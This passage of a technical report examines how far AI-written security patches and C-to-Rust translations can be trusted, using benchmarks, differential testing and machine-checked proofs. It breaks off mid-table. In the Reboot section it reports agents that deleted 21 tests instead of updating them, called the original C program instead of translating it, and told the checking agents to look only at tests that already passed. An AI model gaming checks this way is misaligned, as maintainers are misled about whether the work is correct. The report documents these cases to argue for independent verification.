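Yu and colleagues built the benchmark PVBench to measure how common such patches are. It contains 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects, each with a trigger, a regression suite and the tests that the maintainers added with their fix. The researchers tested three repair tools, each with two language models, running each combination five times on every flaw. The "basic tests" in the table are the trigger and the regression suite. The last column gives the false discovery rate: of the patches that passed the basic tests, the share that failed the maintainers' tests.

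| Tool and model | Pass basic tests | Also pass developer's tests | False discovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |
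| All | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

Altogether, 1,250 of 2,952 accepted patches later failed. The tools differed greatly in how many of their patches passed the basic tests, but much less in the share of those patches that later failed. A high pass rate on the basic tests therefore does not necessarily make a tool's accepted patches more trustworthy.

Trying again does not always help. For 59 of the 209 flaws (28%), the tools produced patches that passed the basic tests but none that passed the developer's tests. If a project had generated 30 patches for one of these flaws and kept any that passed the basic tests, every patch it kept would have failed the developer's tests. Over all attempts, patch coverage falls from about 93% under the basic tests to 65% when the developer's tests are added. Most of that lost coverage was probably illusory, since the extra patches did not do what the maintainers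 wanted.

The researchers compared the 1,702 patches that passed every test with the developers' own fixes. They judged 74% equivalent. Another 12% worked but were harder to justify or maintain, and 3% were slower. The remaining 10% bypassed a check, for example by allocating a buffer far larger than necessary so that a bad index no longer fell outside it. If those also count as wrong, about 48% of the patches that passed the basic tests were wrong by one standard or the other.

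Of the patches that failed the developers' tests, 54% changed roughly the right code but broke a specification or documented behaviour, as in the PHP case. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed. In Python, for instance, a script could crash the interpreter by deleting a required list of fields from a class and then using the class. The tool added a check for a missing value at the point of the crash, while the developers stopped Python from creating the invalid object.

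The remaining 4% followed poor coding practice. One such patch, for the LLVM compiler project, checked for overflow by adding two signed integers and testing whether the result had become smaller. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C++, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the check. A patch like this can work in a test build but fail in a release build with different compiler settings.

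### Newer models

PVBench used models from 2025. Le and colleagues assembled 112 bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. They ran three generations of Claude on these bugs with the same agent software.

| Model | Stops the trigger | Passes regression tests | Passes developer's tests | Share of trigger-stopping patches that fail developer's tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
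| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the trigger, and 33 of those failed the developer's tests. That is a real improvement on Sonnet 4.0, and later models may do better. But a gate that checked only the trigger would have accepted about one wrong patch for every two right ones. The figures come from one run per model, so small differences mean little. The measure in the last column differs slightly from PVBench's false discovery rate, which covers only patches that also passed the regression tests.

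The regression tests rejected very few patches (six of 112 for Opus 4.7). They can still be useful, because an agent may avoid breaking things if it knows its patch must pass them. But they can't make up for a missing developer's test.

Two other experiments, both with Sonnet 4.0, varied what the agent knew. In one, Le and colleagues told the agent how to build and test each project. For C and C++, where every project has its own build procedure, the share of patches that stopped the trigger rose from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developer's tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust projects, which mostly use standard commands.

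In the other experiment, the agent received the trigger itself. The Go triggers were short, readable programs, and showing them to the agent raised the share of patches that stopped the trigger from 69.4% to 95.2% and the share that passed the developer's tests from 41.9% to 48.4%. For C and C++, where most triggers were opaque binary files and the agent already had a crash report, neither figure changed. Letting an agent run an early stage of the gate thus helps it pass that stage, but does much less to make the patch match what the maintainers intended.

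### When a failed test may reflect an acceptable design

A patch can fail a developer's test and still be reasonable, because many of these tests require one exact result. A test for the image-metadata tool Exiv2 specifies the exit code and the wording of the error message. One for Python requires a `TypeError`, so a patch that rejected the same bad input with another kind of error would fail. Le and colleagues accept that some of the maintainers' tests may be too narrow. The categories in PVBench don't show which failed patches were reasonable, because the researchers judged those patches by comparing them with the developers' fixes. They classed a patch in a different function as a misdiagnosis, although a bug can sometimes be sensibly fixed in more than one place.

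Some of the 42.3% is therefore probably unfair to the patches, but most of it probably is not. In the competition study, two reviewers judged whether each patch was correct without using a developer's test as the standard, and they rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed the automatic checks. The flaws, models and agents were different, so the agreement with PVBench is only rough. But if narrow tests were the main cause of the failures in PVBench, the reviewers would probably have rejected far fewer patches.

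The objection is also weaker when the program's behaviour is documented, as it is for `range()`, because a patch that contradicts the documentation is wrong however sensible its design. If the documentation doesn't cover the behaviour and the patch only words an error differently, a maintainer might well accept the patch and change the test. A project can allow for this by having a person review a patch that fails a developer's test, instead of rejecting it automatically. The reviewer then has a specific input on which the patch and the expected result differ, which is easier to judge than a whole diff.

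Some patches fail because of how the tests are run. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch for Fiber, a web framework in Go, that included an updated test file. The maintainers' new test changed the same file, the two edits conflicted, and the evaluation recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one full run. An evaluation can avoid this by restoring the original test files before adding the new ones, and by reporting tests that couldn't run separately from tests that failed.

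### Flaws without a trigger, thin test suites and machine time

This requirement depends on having an input that triggers the flaw, and many flaws are reported without one. Le and colleagues had to write triggers for 37 of their 62 Go bugs because the bug reports did not include any. In the AI Cyber Challenge, five projects had no harness, and the organisers did not score them. Four flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, went unpatched because no team managed to trigger them.

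Fuzzing can supply some of the missing triggers, but its success depends heavily on the programming language. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer for up to six hours at a time, on 16 processor cores per harness, and repeated the runs three times. It found 30 of the 40 planted C flaws but only four of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often have to follow a complicated format, which random changes tend to break, and several of the Java flaws caused endless loops or exhausted memory instead of a clean crash. The competition systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, probably because language models could read the code and construct a suitable input. If a project had required a fuzzer-found trigger for every patch, it could not have accepted patches for most of these Java flaws.

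The alternative is to accept some patches without a trigger, as the competition did. Three teams' systems could write such patches, and all three were cautious. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and took its record on other patches into account, while Lacrosse held its untested patches until half an hour before the deadline. Such patches can be correct. Shadowsocks, a network proxy, had the same overflow in five places in one parsing function, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed copies they had never triggered. But a maintainer who accepts such a patch has no direct test of the no-harm obligation. Regression tests can show that the patch breaks nothing they cover, but a person has to judge whether it fixes anything.

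Thin test suites weaken the preservation check less visibly, since the gate still shows a pass. According to Yu and colleagues, the JavaScript engine QuickJS has about 79,000 lines of code and nearly 80,000 tests. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, has about six million lines and roughly 100 tests. Projects count tests differently, but the gap is so large that passing the suite is much better evidence of preserved behaviour in QuickJS than in Wireshark. Zhang and colleagues name ten planted flaws whose patches changed behaviour without failing a test, four of them in Wireshark. Both PVBench and the 112-bug collection include only flaws for which the maintainers wrote new tests, so their results come from relatively well-tested projects. More wrong patches would probably pass in a project with few tests.

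Build and test time matters most while the agent is still working, because it may try dozens of versions. Wireshark took nearly eight minutes to build on a 128-core machine. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, enough for fewer than four such builds, and it failed to patch a Wireshark flaw that one of its own agents could fix when run alone. Some teams saved time by reusing unchanged parts of the program, or by testing each draft on one trigger and running the full set only before submission. Even a slow final check of a finished patch takes only hours, while vendors typically take weeks to fix a flaw.

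## Replacing the vulnerable code with a memory-safe rewrite

A memory-safe language can rule out some errors on every input, including errors nobody has found yet, whereas tests check a patch only on the inputs that somebody runs. DARPA's research programme *TRACTOR* (Translating All C to Rust) is based on this idea. DARPA argues that two decades of bug-finding tools have not solved the problem of memory errors in C and C++, and that it is better to use languages whose compilers reject unsafe programs. The programme aims to translate old C code automatically into Rust as good as a skilled developer would write.

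In his slides *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach, who manages DARPA's automatic translation programme, TRACTOR, lists a dozen earlier remedies, including developer training, fuzzing and sandboxing. Six teams started work on TRACTOR in June 2025. At the time of the slides, DARPA had tested the teams only on small C programs written for the tests, and Wallach thought it was too early to pick a winner. Most of the evidence on automatic translation therefore comes from other projects.

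### What the compiler checks

Here is a direct Rust translation of `store_name`, the function that copies a name into a 16-byte buffer.

```rust
fn store_name(buf: &mut [u8; 16], name: &[u8]) -> i32 {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < name.len() {
        buf[i] = name[i];
        i += 1;
    }
    buf[i] = 0;
    0
}
```

The type `[u8; 16]` includes the length of the buffer. Before each write, the program checks `i` and halts if it is 16 or more. It therefore halts at the seventeenth letter of a 100-letter name, or at the closing zero of a 16-letter name, before it can damage adjacent memory.

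Rust checks the buffer's bounds while the program runs, so the compiler accepts the function even though a long name would halt the program. The maintainers wanted the function to return −1 and keep the old name, so the Rust version needs the same length check as the C patch. A mistake in that check is less dangerous in Rust. If the check uses 16 instead of 15, the C program writes past the end of the buffer, while the Rust program halts.

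The compiler enforces Rust's ownership rules before the program runs. Every value has one owner, and Rust releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value can have either several references that read it or one that can change it, and no reference may outlive the value. If part of the program keeps a reference to the stored name for later display and then calls `store_name` to replace the name, the compiler rejects the code because `store_name` would change a buffer that other code can still read. The same rules prevent a program from using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice.

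The C version kept its buffer in a global variable. Safe Rust does not allow a plain writable global, because two threads might change it at once. The translation therefore takes the buffer as an argument, and every caller has to change too.

Rust also has `unsafe` blocks. Inside one, code can follow raw pointers (plain memory addresses, as in C), write to global variables and call C functions, and the compiler does not check that these operations are valid. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses. Reviewers can at least search for `unsafe` to find the code that needs the closest reading.

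According to Wallach, rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows, use-after-free, double frees and type confusion (treating data of one type as another). Many security flaws have other causes. A function that doesn't check whether the user may read a file still compiles in safe Rust. A program can also halt on a missing value, which Wallach says caused a Cloudflare outage in November 2025.

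The compiler doesn't compare the new program with the old one either. A translator might store names in Rust's standard string type, which accepts only valid UTF-8 text. The name "José" in an older encoding would then cause an error, even though the C function copied its bytes unchanged.

### Two routes to Rust, and a way to keep the C

One way to rewrite C in Rust starts with a tool that applies fixed translation rules. C2Rust, the most widely used of these tools, turns every C pointer into a raw pointer. Sim, Cho and colleagues point out in *ENCRUST* (2026) that the resulting Rust is no safer than the original C. It is also long. In Wallach's slides, a three-line C program that prints a greeting becomes more than 30 lines of Rust.

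A language model then cleans up the output. ENCRUST, built by Sim and colleagues, does this one function at a time. It splits each function into a safe inner function, which the model writes, and a thin wrapper that keeps the old name and raw pointers so callers do not have to change yet. After each step, the system compiles the whole program and runs its tests, and it restores the unsafe version if anything fails. Once the functions are finished, it removes the wrappers, and an agent works on problems that involve many files, such as global variables. Sim and colleagues report much less unsafe code in 15 programs, all of which still passed their tests.

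The other route is to have the model translate the C directly. *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first creates a Rust project with placeholder functions that compile, then has a model fill them in. On industrial projects, 92% of the translated modules compiled and 90% of the tests passed. But when Sim and colleagues tried EvoC2Rust on seven standard command-line programs, none of the results compiled. Sim and colleagues developed a competing system, but their result suggests that success on one set of projects may not carry over to another.

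Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, one TRACTOR team's plan, combines rules and models, and adds a tool meant to formally verify that the old and new programs behave alike.

A project can also keep its C code and have the compiler add bounds checks. In `store_name`, the declaration of `buf` already gives its length, so the compiler can check each write. Where a function receives only a pointer, someone has to add an annotation stating how much memory the pointer covers. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that added such annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, and corrected the compiler errors and test failures that followed.

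Attackers once used an overflow in libwebp as part of an iPhone exploit that required no action by the phone's owner. Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made this flaw and most other overflows in the annotated code unexploitable. They don't claim this for use-after-free errors, and a caught overflow still halts the program. But the code stays in a language its maintainers know, and callers need few changes. CodeMender used a language model to judge whether an edited function still did the same job, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

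### Six interpreters

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Reboot, which was used on six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Memory errors in interpreters are especially dangerous because interpreters often process untrusted input.

Reboot first removes features from the C program in stages. Its smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print fixed text. Agents translate that version into Rust, then restore the features in stages. At each stage one agent writes the code, another runs the tests and looks for cheating such as hard-coded answers, and a third reviews the code and rejects unsafe blocks. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

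| Program | Lines of C | Lines of Rust | Hours | Model cost | Human interventions | New tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awk | 6,332 | 9,514 | 36.0 | $714 | 1 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 6,784 | 27.7 | $463 | 1 | 79% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 14,259 | 46.2 | $971 | 4 | 70% |
| wren | 8,325 | 12,191 | 46.2 | $950 | 8 | 92% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 16,235 | 44.8 | $958 | 4 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 24,348 | 90.5 | $1,782 | 11 | 62% |

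None of the six translations had unsafe blocks, and all of them passed every test Reboot had used. The last column comes from tests the researchers wrote separately, using the original C programs to get the expected results.

The C version of mujs passes 9,853 tests in a larger, public test suite for JavaScript. The Rust version passes 8,268 of those, so about one in six now fails. The researchers also translated mujs without removing features first, and that version passes only 3,538 of the 9,853. Both translations passed all 187 of the original tests, which reached 88% of the lines in the C program, so the difference between them did not show up in those tests.

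The security results were much better. The researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. They classified 15 of these as involving memory errors. The translation eliminated 11 of the 15 outright. In the other four, the memory corruption was gone, but the program could still fail in another way, for example by running out of memory. Of the five flaws that didn't involve memory errors, two survived. Both allowed unlimited recursion, which exhausts the stack in Rust as it does in C. The original trigger for one of them ran cleanly on the Rust program, and only a manual review showed that the flaw was still there.

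People intervened 29 times, for about five minutes each. Only three interventions were design decisions, such as which operating-system functions picoc should drop and which it should reach through an existing Rust library. More often, a person had to clarify the task or correct an agent, such as one that had removed 21 tests instead of updating them. In a separate attempt to translate pocketpy in one step, an agent at first called the original C program instead of translating it, and the managing agent later told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. A project that uses such a system therefore needs to keep the final tests out of the agents' reach.

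Five of the six Rust programs took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as the C versions on a typical test. All these results come from single runs with a model from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers originally wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it to Rust in May 2026 using a pre-release Anthropic model. This is not an independent account, because Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

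The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner kept its structure in the Rust version so people could compare the two side by side. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, two copies that had not written it looked for mistakes. One of them noticed that the Rust code would free memory that a C library was still using. The code had compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

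Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they ran on both versions, and they made over a million checks on each platform. Sumner merged the port after 11 days, once every test passed. The diff added 1,009,272 lines. Using the model would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

By July he knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument always runs. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its argument from release builds. One of these assertions contained the call that added a file to the development server's list for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but failed for some projects in release builds.

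Another regression shows the benefit of bounds checks. A placeholder value in the port reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached the new limit, which exposed an off-by-one error that the port had copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check halted the program before it could write past the end of an array. On macOS and Linux, Bun's developers had compiled the Zig version without such checks.

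About 4% of the new code was inside unsafe blocks, mostly because Bun uses large C and C++ libraries. In principle a reviewer could concentrate on those 27,000 lines, but errors in them can affect the rest of the code. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of a bug report from the week of the merge, describes a function that could return a reference to memory that no longer existed, even when the calling code was entirely safe. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe.

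Bun's developers patched 36 security issues in the same week, according to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), though some of these may have been in the Zig version too. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixed issues in October. Neither total measures the port's quality, because a large project has bugs from many sources.

Some outside evidence also favours the port. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, tested a script that leaked memory. Under the last Zig version, the script's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while under the Rust version it stayed below about 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds.

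*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Sumner had promised it for 7 July, and that users went longer without a stable release than at any time since 2022. The release also contained many new features, so the port was probably not the only cause of the delay. But people who stayed on stable versions had to wait until 20 August for the fixes in the release.

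### Running the translations against the original C

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Only one had tested its own check on translations known to be wrong. Eleven of the 34 had published both the original C and their Rust in a form other people could run. Hassnain ran both versions of each program on newly generated inputs and compared all their outputs, a method called differential testing.

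A translation can behave differently from the original program without being wrong. One of Wallach's examples is a C program that copies the user's password into an eight-byte buffer and compares it with "s3cr8tpw". A longer entry can overwrite a neighbouring variable that records success, which lets the user in. Even the correct password overflows the buffer, because its eight characters are followed by a closing zero byte. Both overflows are undefined behaviour in C, so a Rust version doesn't have to reproduce their results.

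Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C program passed three checks on the same input:

- sanitizers for memory errors and undefined behaviour reported nothing, with either of two compilers;
- the output was the same at three levels of compiler optimisation, since a change can reveal that the program reads memory it never set;
- the output was the same whether the compiler treated characters as signed or unsigned numbers.

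Hassnain also excluded inputs that broke a documented requirement of the original program. The rules are so strict that a crash in one translation of `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, did not count, because the C program adds zero to a null pointer on every input, which is technically undefined behavior. The rules also mean that the re-test checks only whether a translation preserves the original program's behavior. Hassnain had to leave out inputs that trigger a buffer overflow, and the original C can't show what a repaired program should do with them.

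Hassnain found faulty published translations from all eleven systems. They contained 160 defects, counting each faulty mechanism once regardless of how many inputs it affected. Of these, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code, so a maintainer might prefer the Rust version. The remaining defect involved shifting a negative number.

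Of the 126 faulty translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks. The table covers the eight systems for which Hassnain tested at least four translations and could find the check results. For each of the other three systems, one translation was faulty and the developers had not published whether it had passed their check.

| System | Translations tested | Faulty | Faulty but accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
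| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a "translation" may be a short function or a whole program.

C2SaferRust, which cleans up C2Rust output with a language model, produced one of the clearest defects. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file, while `tail -n 3` prints the last three lines. The C program records the choice in a global variable called `count_lines` and reads it again when it prints. The model's version stored the choice in a new local variable and never copied it to the global one, so the printing code used the default and `tail -c 3` printed three lines. The compiler did not reject the code because both variables were valid and the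 program made no memory error. The system's log lists the rewrite as passing its tests, but the published version failed one of them when Hassnain reran them.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the published check never compared the translation with the original on an input that would have exposed the defect. In VERT, a translated function that should compute n(2n − 1) computed n² instead, so for n = 3 it returned 9, while the original C returned 15. VERT's records show that the function passed both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool that examines every input within a limit. But the published fuzzing command only replayed saved inputs, and this function had none. The model checker was limited to the inputs 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree, and it never reached the comparison anyway.

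Many of the defects in ACTOR involved parsing numbers from text. C's input functions skip a space before a number and, given "3.14" where they expect an integer, read the 3. Rust's usual function rejects both inputs. Scripts that depend on the old behaviour would stop working, even though a Rust programmer might consider the change an improvement.

The true number of defects is probably higher than 160. When Hassnain planted errors in correct translations, the re-test caught between 20% of them (for C2SaferRust) and 91% (for PtrTrans). However, some developers did not publish their best translations, and FLOURINE's fuzzer had correctly rejected all six faulty files that its developers later published as successes. A system's check worked when it compared complete outputs on a suitable input. Before accepting a rewrite, a maintainer could ask for the same comparison on inputs the translating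 agent has never seen.

### What a rewrite costs, and the case for leaving old code alone

The benefit of a rewrite depends on how many of a project's flaws are memory errors. Wallach puts the share at roughly 70% for critical systems such as Chrome and Windows, citing Microsoft data presented in May 2023. That figure is more than three years old and describes large programs written mainly in C and C++. A project already written in Java or Python would benefit much less.

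Checking a Rust rewrite now probably costs more than writing it. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Reboot's model costs were 6 to 11 cents per line of C, and Bun's were about 31 cents per line of Zig. The model costs leave out engineers' time and most of the checking, so comparing them with the estimate isn't fair, but the gap is so large that writing the code is probably no longer the main expense. Wallach also thinks translating the code is easier than getting evidence that the two programs are equivalent, partly because many old projects have poor tests.

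A large rewrite also loses the advantage of a small diff. Sumner read a lot of Bun's new code himself, but otherwise he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust. Rewriting a single function keeps the diff smaller, but either the function's callers have to change or the project needs unsafe wrappers between the two languages.

Maintainers who don't know Rust can't properly review the rewrite or repair it later. Wallach expects Rust's growing popularity to make programmers easier to hire or train, but that won't help a volunteer project with two maintainers and no budget. Sumner says his team finds the new code easy to follow because it closely resembles the old. But a line-by-line port tends to keep more of the old pointers and therefore more unsafe code. Idiomatic Rust is safer but harder to compare with the original.

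Google has rewritten sensitive parts of Android in Rust more gradually, over several years. Wallach reports that Android now has substantially fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities, though still some, but he gives no figures. Some engineers go further and conclude from Android that writing new code in safe languages brings most of the gain, and that old code can largely stay as it is. They reason that people have had years to find and fix the flaws in old code, so new code has more flaws per line. A rewrite replaces code that has had years of use with code that has had none, and the defects Hassnain found suggest that this is a loss.

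AI systems that find vulnerabilities weaken this argument, because they make it easier to search old code for flaws. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, they found real flaws in open-source projects besides the ones the organisers had planted. A policy for new code also doesn't fix a flaw already reported in old code, so the maintainers still have to patch the C or replace it.

A project can fix an urgent flaw with a short C patch or bounds annotations and rewrite the component later. A rewrite makes most sense for components that keep producing memory errors and read untrusted data. Wallach would start with parsers, which turn incoming bytes into a program's internal data. He suggests that hand-written parsers may account for 80% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++, though he calls that figure arguable. Parsers also suit differential testing, because a project can run the old and new versions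 on the same files and compare the results.

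## Requiring a machine-checked proof

Where differential testing is not enough, a project could require each patch to come with a proof that it is safe, and check the proof with a program before merging the patch.

Requiring a machine-checked proof seems to suit AI-written patches especially well. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because it does not matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. If Kleppmann is right, maintainers have to trust only the checker and the wording of the theorem, not the model that wrote the patch and the proof.

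Most of the recent work uses the proof assistants Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Lean. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small core program accepts each step only if it follows from fixed rules of logic. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) instead has a language model write the specifications in ordinary English and then judge whether the code meets them. This may find many bugs, but the model stays in the trusted base, and no independent checker catches its mistakes.

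### Proof-carrying code

George Necula described this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may write only to certain memory. The owner's software uses the program's instructions to calculate a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier sends a proof of that formula with the program, and the owner's software checks it.

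The supplier has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the owner's software can check it quickly and mechanically. The supplier can't substitute a proof about some other program, because the owner's software calculates the formula from the code it received. If someone alters the code on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select network traffic.

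For an AI-written patch, the agent is the supplier and the maintainers are the owner. The arrangement works only if the maintainers' side produces the statement to be proved, because an agent that could edit the statement could replace it with something trivial.

### Three theorems about one buffer

A proof can show that a patch rules out one kind of error, that it keeps the old behaviour on harmless inputs, or that it does everything the developers want. For example, `store_name` can be patched with the one-line check `if (strlen(name) > 15) return -1;`. If n is the length of the name, the first zero byte is at `name[n]`.

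The first theorem is that for every name, every write to `buf[i]` has i ≤ 15. The proof is short enough to do by hand.

1. If n > 15, the function returns before it writes anything.
2. Otherwise n ≤ 15. Each time the program reaches the loop's test, i ≤ n. This holds at the start, because i = 0. If the loop body then runs, `name[i]` is not zero, so i is not n and must be smaller. The write therefore goes to index 14 at most, and adding 1 to i leaves i ≤ n.
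3. The loop stops when `name[i]` is zero. The first zero is at n, and i ≤ n, so i = n. The closing zero goes to index n, which is 15 at most.

The statement i ≤ n is a loop invariant, a fact that holds on every pass through the loop. Finding a good invariant is often the hardest part of proving something about a program. If the check used 16 instead of 15, step 3 would allow a write to index 16, and the proof would fail at the faulty line.

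The proof assumes that the name ends in a zero byte and that nothing changes the name while the function runs. These assumptions are easy to overlook, but a proof checker would not accept the proof until somebody had written both down.

The second theorem is that for every name with n ≤ 15 and any initial contents of `buf`, the patched function returns the same value as the old one and leaves the same bytes in `buf`. The third theorem fully specifies the patched function. If n ≤ 15, the function stores the name with its terminating zero and returns 0. If n > 15, it returns −1 and leaves `buf` unchanged.

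| Patch | Never writes past the buffer | Same results for names up to 15 letters | Meets the full specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject names over 15 letters | true | true | true |
| Reject names over 16 letters | false | true | false |
| Reject names over 8 letters | true | false | false |
| Cut long names to 15 letters | true | true | false |

The first theorem covers the no-harm obligation for one kind of harm, and the second covers preservation. Only the third covers intent, and it requires someone to write down what the function should do with a long name. The first two don't require this, because the buffer size and the old code already determine their content.

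### Checking up to a set length

Bounded model checking is similar to proof but takes less work. The tool treats the input as unknown, follows each loop up to a fixed number of times, and uses a solver to check whether any input within that limit causes an error. It doesn't require invariants, and when it finds an error, it produces an input that people can run.

A tool that checks only a fixed number of loop passes can also miss errors that need one more. The original `store_name` first writes outside its buffer after 16 passes, when it adds the closing zero to a 16-letter name, so a tool that stopped after 14 would find nothing wrong with it. Some tools can check whether any execution goes past the limit, and if none does, the result covers every execution. The copying loop in the correct patch never runs more than 15 times, so a slightly higher limit would cover it completely, but `strlen`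 has its own loop, and the number of passes it makes grows with the length of the name.

### Refinement

To compare two whole programs, researchers use refinement. A behaviour is a record of what an observer could see in one run: the inputs, the outputs and the final result. Write Beh(P) for the set of all behaviours of a program P. The new program P′ refines P if

Beh(P′) ⊆ Beh(P),

so that everything the new program can do is something the old one was allowed to do.

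Under this definition, a rewrite can remove the overflow and still refine the original. The C standard permits any result after undefined behaviour, so for a 100-letter name Beh(P) contains every possible outcome. The new program may therefore return −1, or halt as a direct Rust translation would. For "Ada" the old function has only one outcome, and the new program has to match it.

The same freedom makes refinement a weak guarantee on dangerous inputs. A program that erased the disk on receiving a 100-letter name would also refine `store_name`. So would the patch with the limit of 16, because the old function had no defined result for a 16-letter name. Any program also refines itself, flaws included. Refinement therefore guarantees only that the new program preserves the old one's defined behavior. The no-harm obligation depends on the Rust compiler's rules in a Rust rewrite and needs its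 own proof in a C patch.

A logic flaw is different because its behaviour is defined. Suppose a C function returns any file a user requests without checking permissions. A faithful translation must do the same, so a repaired version that checks permissions does not refine the original. Somebody has to write a new specification, such as "return the file only if this user may read it", before the repair can be proved correct.

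An experiment by Anthropic suggests that a model finds many more bugs when it is told which rule the code violates. *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old logic bugs in SQLite and three compression and image libraries. In one method, the model wrote informal arguments that the code was correct and looked for places where they failed. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. The comparison is only suggestive, because a supplied rule also hints at where to look and no proof checker was involved.

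### R2C2

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, which works in six steps to prove that a Rust translation refines the C program it came from.

1. The user supplies the C source, the Rust translation, the name of the function to compare and any limits on its inputs, such as that a list is never empty.
2. An AI agent matches up the arguments. Where the C function takes a pointer and a length and the Rust function takes a single slice, the agent records that both stand for a list.
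3. The two compilers translate the programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that both use on the way to machine code. The existing mathematical definitions of C and Rust don't describe behaviour in the same terms, but a single definition of LLVM IR serves for both programs.
4. Ordinary software writes out the theorem and most of the proof. Those parts are the same for every translation, and the researchers proved them in advance.
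5. A second agent proves the one part that is specific to these two programs.
6. Rocq checks the result, and R2C2 confirms that the agent has not added assumptions or left gaps. The agent cannot weaken the theorem.

In step 5 the agent follows both programs from the same input and shows that their data keep matching. For example, one function looks for duplicates in a list by copying it, sorting the copy and comparing neighbouring elements. The C version keeps its copy in an array on the stack, and the Rust version uses a growable vector. The agent shows that the two copies match before and after sorting, and that the two loops always compare the same pair of elements. The last fact is again a loop invariant. Because it holds after any number of passes, the proof covers lists of every length.

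If the agent concludes that the theorem is false, it proposes an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 runs both programs on that input and discards it if the C program performs an undefined operation.

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs that GPT-6 Sol had translated into Rust, and compared it with two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure. VERT combines random tests with bounded model checking, here limited to 14 passes per loop. RustAssure runs the programs on unknown inputs, here with arrays of 100 elements.

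| Tool | Proved, or found no difference | Reported a difference | No result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
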